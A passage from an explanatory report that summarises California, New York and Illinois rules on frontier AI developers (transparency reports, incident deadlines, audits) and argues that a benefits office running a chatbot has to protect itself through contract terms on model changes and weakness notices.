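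A covered developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how outsiders were involved. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent (Fisher Phillips, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*).

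New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

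The benefits office is not a frontier developer, so none of these laws specifies how accurate its chatbot must be, how to open it or when to close it. A leaked address or a wrong answer about an eviction is also far below California's threshold for catastrophe. Privacy and discrimination laws may still apply to such failures, but they don't set release stages.

The office can't count on the incident reports for a warning. California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027, which is too slow for an office that has to decide tonight whether to switch off its file lookup. Its contract with the developer should require notice before the model changes, continued access to the old version while the office tests the new one, and a phone call within hours if somebody finds a weakness that affects the office's service.
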